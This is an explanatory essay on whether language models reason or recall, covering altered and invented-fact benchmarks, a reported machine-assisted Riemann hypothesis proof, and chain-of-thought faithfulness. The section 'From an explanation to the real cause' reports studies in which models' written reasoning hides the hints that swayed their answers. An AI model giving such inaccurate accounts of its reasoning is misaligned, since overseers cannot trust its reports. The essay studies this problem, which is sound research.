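In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) altered 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a difficult American university competition. Some versions only renamed the variables. Others changed the setting so that the same proof plan led to a different answer. The median drop in accuracy across 18 models was about 2 percentage points with new names and about 10 with a new setting. The strongest models also lost accuracy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, fell from 78.4% to 63.5%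 with a new setting.

Recall alone could not have produced that 63.5%, because the new versions had new answers. The drop suggests that familiarity helped, but some of the new problems may simply be harder. For example, the answer to a problem about the shape of a buoy was originally (2/5)√5, but in the new version it is the root of a cubic equation. A person who knew the original solution might also struggle with the new version, but Hao and colleagues did not test people.

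Problems other than poor reasoning can also make a model fail an altered test. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), Golikov and colleagues distorted the text of problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, in 13 ways. Closed models mostly handled the distortions well, while some open models scored zero on certain ones. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52% on average, which the researchers attribute to the model mistaking garbled text for an attack. The drop is therefore weak evidence about how well it does mathematics.

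### Invented facts

Researchers can also keep the reasoning the same and remove the familiar facts. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of every article with invented people, places, dates and numbers, while preserving the logic. For example, if an article said that 14 casualties included nine injured and five dead, the invented numbers also had to add up.

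All nine models did worse on the invented articles. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the facts, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Letting one model reason for longer did not close the gap. In the three models described in most detail, accuracy was lower when the researchers replaced about half of the facts than when they replaced all of them. This may be because the models' stored knowledge about the remaining real names conflicted with the text.

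Yet the models seldom just recalled the real answer instead of reasoning. If they had, their mistakes on the invented articles would have repeated that answer, but only 1.0% to 3.2% of their reasoning failures did. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the nine, correctly answered 92.3% of all the questions about invented articles, compared with 95.7% for the real ones. These models evidently reason more easily with familiar facts but can mostly manage without them. This fits better with Greenblatt's view that the differences are matters of degree than with a sharp divide between knowing and reasoning.

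A third approach looks for signs of recall inside the model. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts earlier evidence from Hong and colleagues that a single direction in a model's activity can separate questions that call for reasoning from those that call for facts. But even when this direction indicates that a question calls for reasoning, the model could still answer it from memory.

### Mathematics that nobody could look up

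A result that did not exist when the model was trained is the hardest evidence to explain as recall. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

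*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the right counterpart of that setting. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him. The proof adapts an argument by Stepanov that relies on multiplicity, or counting the same root several times. Multiplicity has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, so the proof imitates it with a chain of theta lifts, which carry certain highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Claude worked out how long the chain should be.

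Stored knowledge still mattered a great deal, as an earlier result shows. The Riemann hypothesis states that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line, and mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the figure to 67.2% by combining several lines of published work in a new way. After its first 650 ideas failed, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, and they searched 54 papers to check that nobody had already found the result.

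These results show that models can do more than repeat what they have stored. They also weaken Newman's suggestion that models might solve open problems without providing insight, since Alpöge describes several surprising ideas. But the results don't establish that Claude found those ideas as a mathematician would, because nobody has traced the steps inside the model. Like Claude, mathematicians combine published results and discard hundreds of failed attempts, but they can't run 60 copies of themselves. Success in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, also may not carry over to work such as practising law.

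### From an explanation to the real cause

A person who wants to know how a model reached an answer can ask it, or read the working that many models now write out first. Claude's account of how it adds, which described carrying a 1 that its internal steps did not include, is a warning against taking such explanations at face value. Experiments with hints measure how often the problem occurs:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
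2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. If the model switches to C, check whether its written reasoning mentions the professor.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and found rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. Someone who reads only the answer will therefore usually miss the hint's influence.

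The exact rates are uncertain. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall figures up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to look at option C again and find a sound argument for it. If the model answers C because of that argument, its written reasoning omits the opinion but still describes how it reached the answer.

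A more direct test is to change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The answer depended heavily on the written steps in some tasks and much less in others. Passing this test on one task therefore doesn't show that a model's explanations can be trusted on another.

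A fluent explanation isn't a sign of good reasoning either. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a red herring to questions from a graduate economics exam without changing the correct answers. Accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points, but the models still wrote complete explanations that agreed with their wrong answers. If anything, they rated the altered questions as easier.

People misreport their reasons too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, no shopper mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with plausible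 general theories about what causes such choices.

By this measure the shoppers did worse than any model in Young's study. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because the models had the hint in writing, while nothing drew the shoppers' attention to position. But since people also give unfaithful explanations, an unfaithful explanation from a model is no evidence that it reasons differently from a person.

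Language models have some ability to report their own states. Young cites work by Kadavath and colleagues showing that models can predict, to a useful degree, whether they will answer a question correctly. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the pattern of activity that represents a concept, added it to Claude's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether Claude noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. It could not have learned the answer from the conversation, so some of its reports must depend on its internal activity, but it missed the concept too often for anyone to rely on them.

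### From a human-like error to a human-like process

When models and people make the same mistake, that can be evidence that they use a similar process, especially if other measurements agree. Many people accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true, although it doesn't follow. In 2024 Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported that language models have the same weakness. People and models both did better at logic when the correct answer agreed with common knowledge. Models also tended to be less confident on the questions that took people longer, which coincidentally similar errors would not explain.

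This is a good match, but it doesn't show that people and models take the same steps. It also didn't extend to every task. In the Wason selection task, people must decide which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The larger models did much better than people on this task and made different mistakes.

Another error that models share with people turned out to have a different cause. Some models say that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Children learning decimals make the same mistake, often because 11 is larger than 8. In 2024, researchers at Transluce, an AI research lab, examined a version of Llama 3.1 that made this error and found activity in neurons associated with Bible verses and the September 11 attacks. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and 11 September comes after 8 September. When the researchers switched off these neurons,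 the model did better. Explaining place value to the model would therefore not address the cause of its error.

Even similar models can fail for different reasons. In *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), Han, Rizk and Santosh made trivial changes to school mathematics problems, such as swapping names or writing numbers in another format. Three open models changed their answers on 28.8% to 45.1% of the problems. The internal pattern of failure differed between models, and in Mistral-7B it was so spread out that restoring single parts of the network corrected only three of 60 answers. A model and a person could likewise make the same kind of mistake in different ways.

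Mistakes that people never make are slightly easier to interpret. Gwern points out that image networks have remained vulnerable to adversarial examples for over a decade, while attempts to fool people in the same way have had debatable success. This is evidence that networks and people differ, but the difference could be in how they process images rather than how they reason about them.

### What storage density adds

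We can't answer any of these questions from bits per parameter. A model can recall an answer only if it has stored it, which depends on its training data and on how much it stores in total. A model with twice as many parameters and half the density could store the same answers. Models store a lot and are trained on far more text than any person has read, which is a good reason to test them on altered problems, but we can't predict from this how well they will do.

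Storage density is also a poor guide to whether a model explains its reasoning accurately. Well-trained transformers can all store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, yet the models in Young's study acknowledged hints at rates from 40% to 90%. Young found that a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its number of parameters did. People, who store far less per synapse, also give false accounts of their choices. The three models that Han and colleagues compared made different kinds of errors despite being similar in size.

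Dense storage is not evidence against a human analogy either. A model that has memorised a lot may still work out a new answer, describe its reasons correctly, or make a mistake for the same reason a person would.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A high score on familiar problems | The model can answer problems like these | Whether it recalled the answers or worked them out |
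| A similar score on altered or invented problems | The model has an ability that goes beyond stored answers | Whether it takes the steps a person would |
| A proof that nobody had found before | The model can contribute new ideas | How it found them, and whether it can do so in other fields |
| A written explanation | A guess about the cause that researchers can test | Whether the answer changes when the stated reason does |
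| A human-like mistake | A reason to look for a shared cause | What the cause is |
| An internal step that changes the answer when researchers edit it | The model can use that step on that task | What it does on other tasks |
| Storage density alone | None of the three inferences, and no case against them | All of the questions above |
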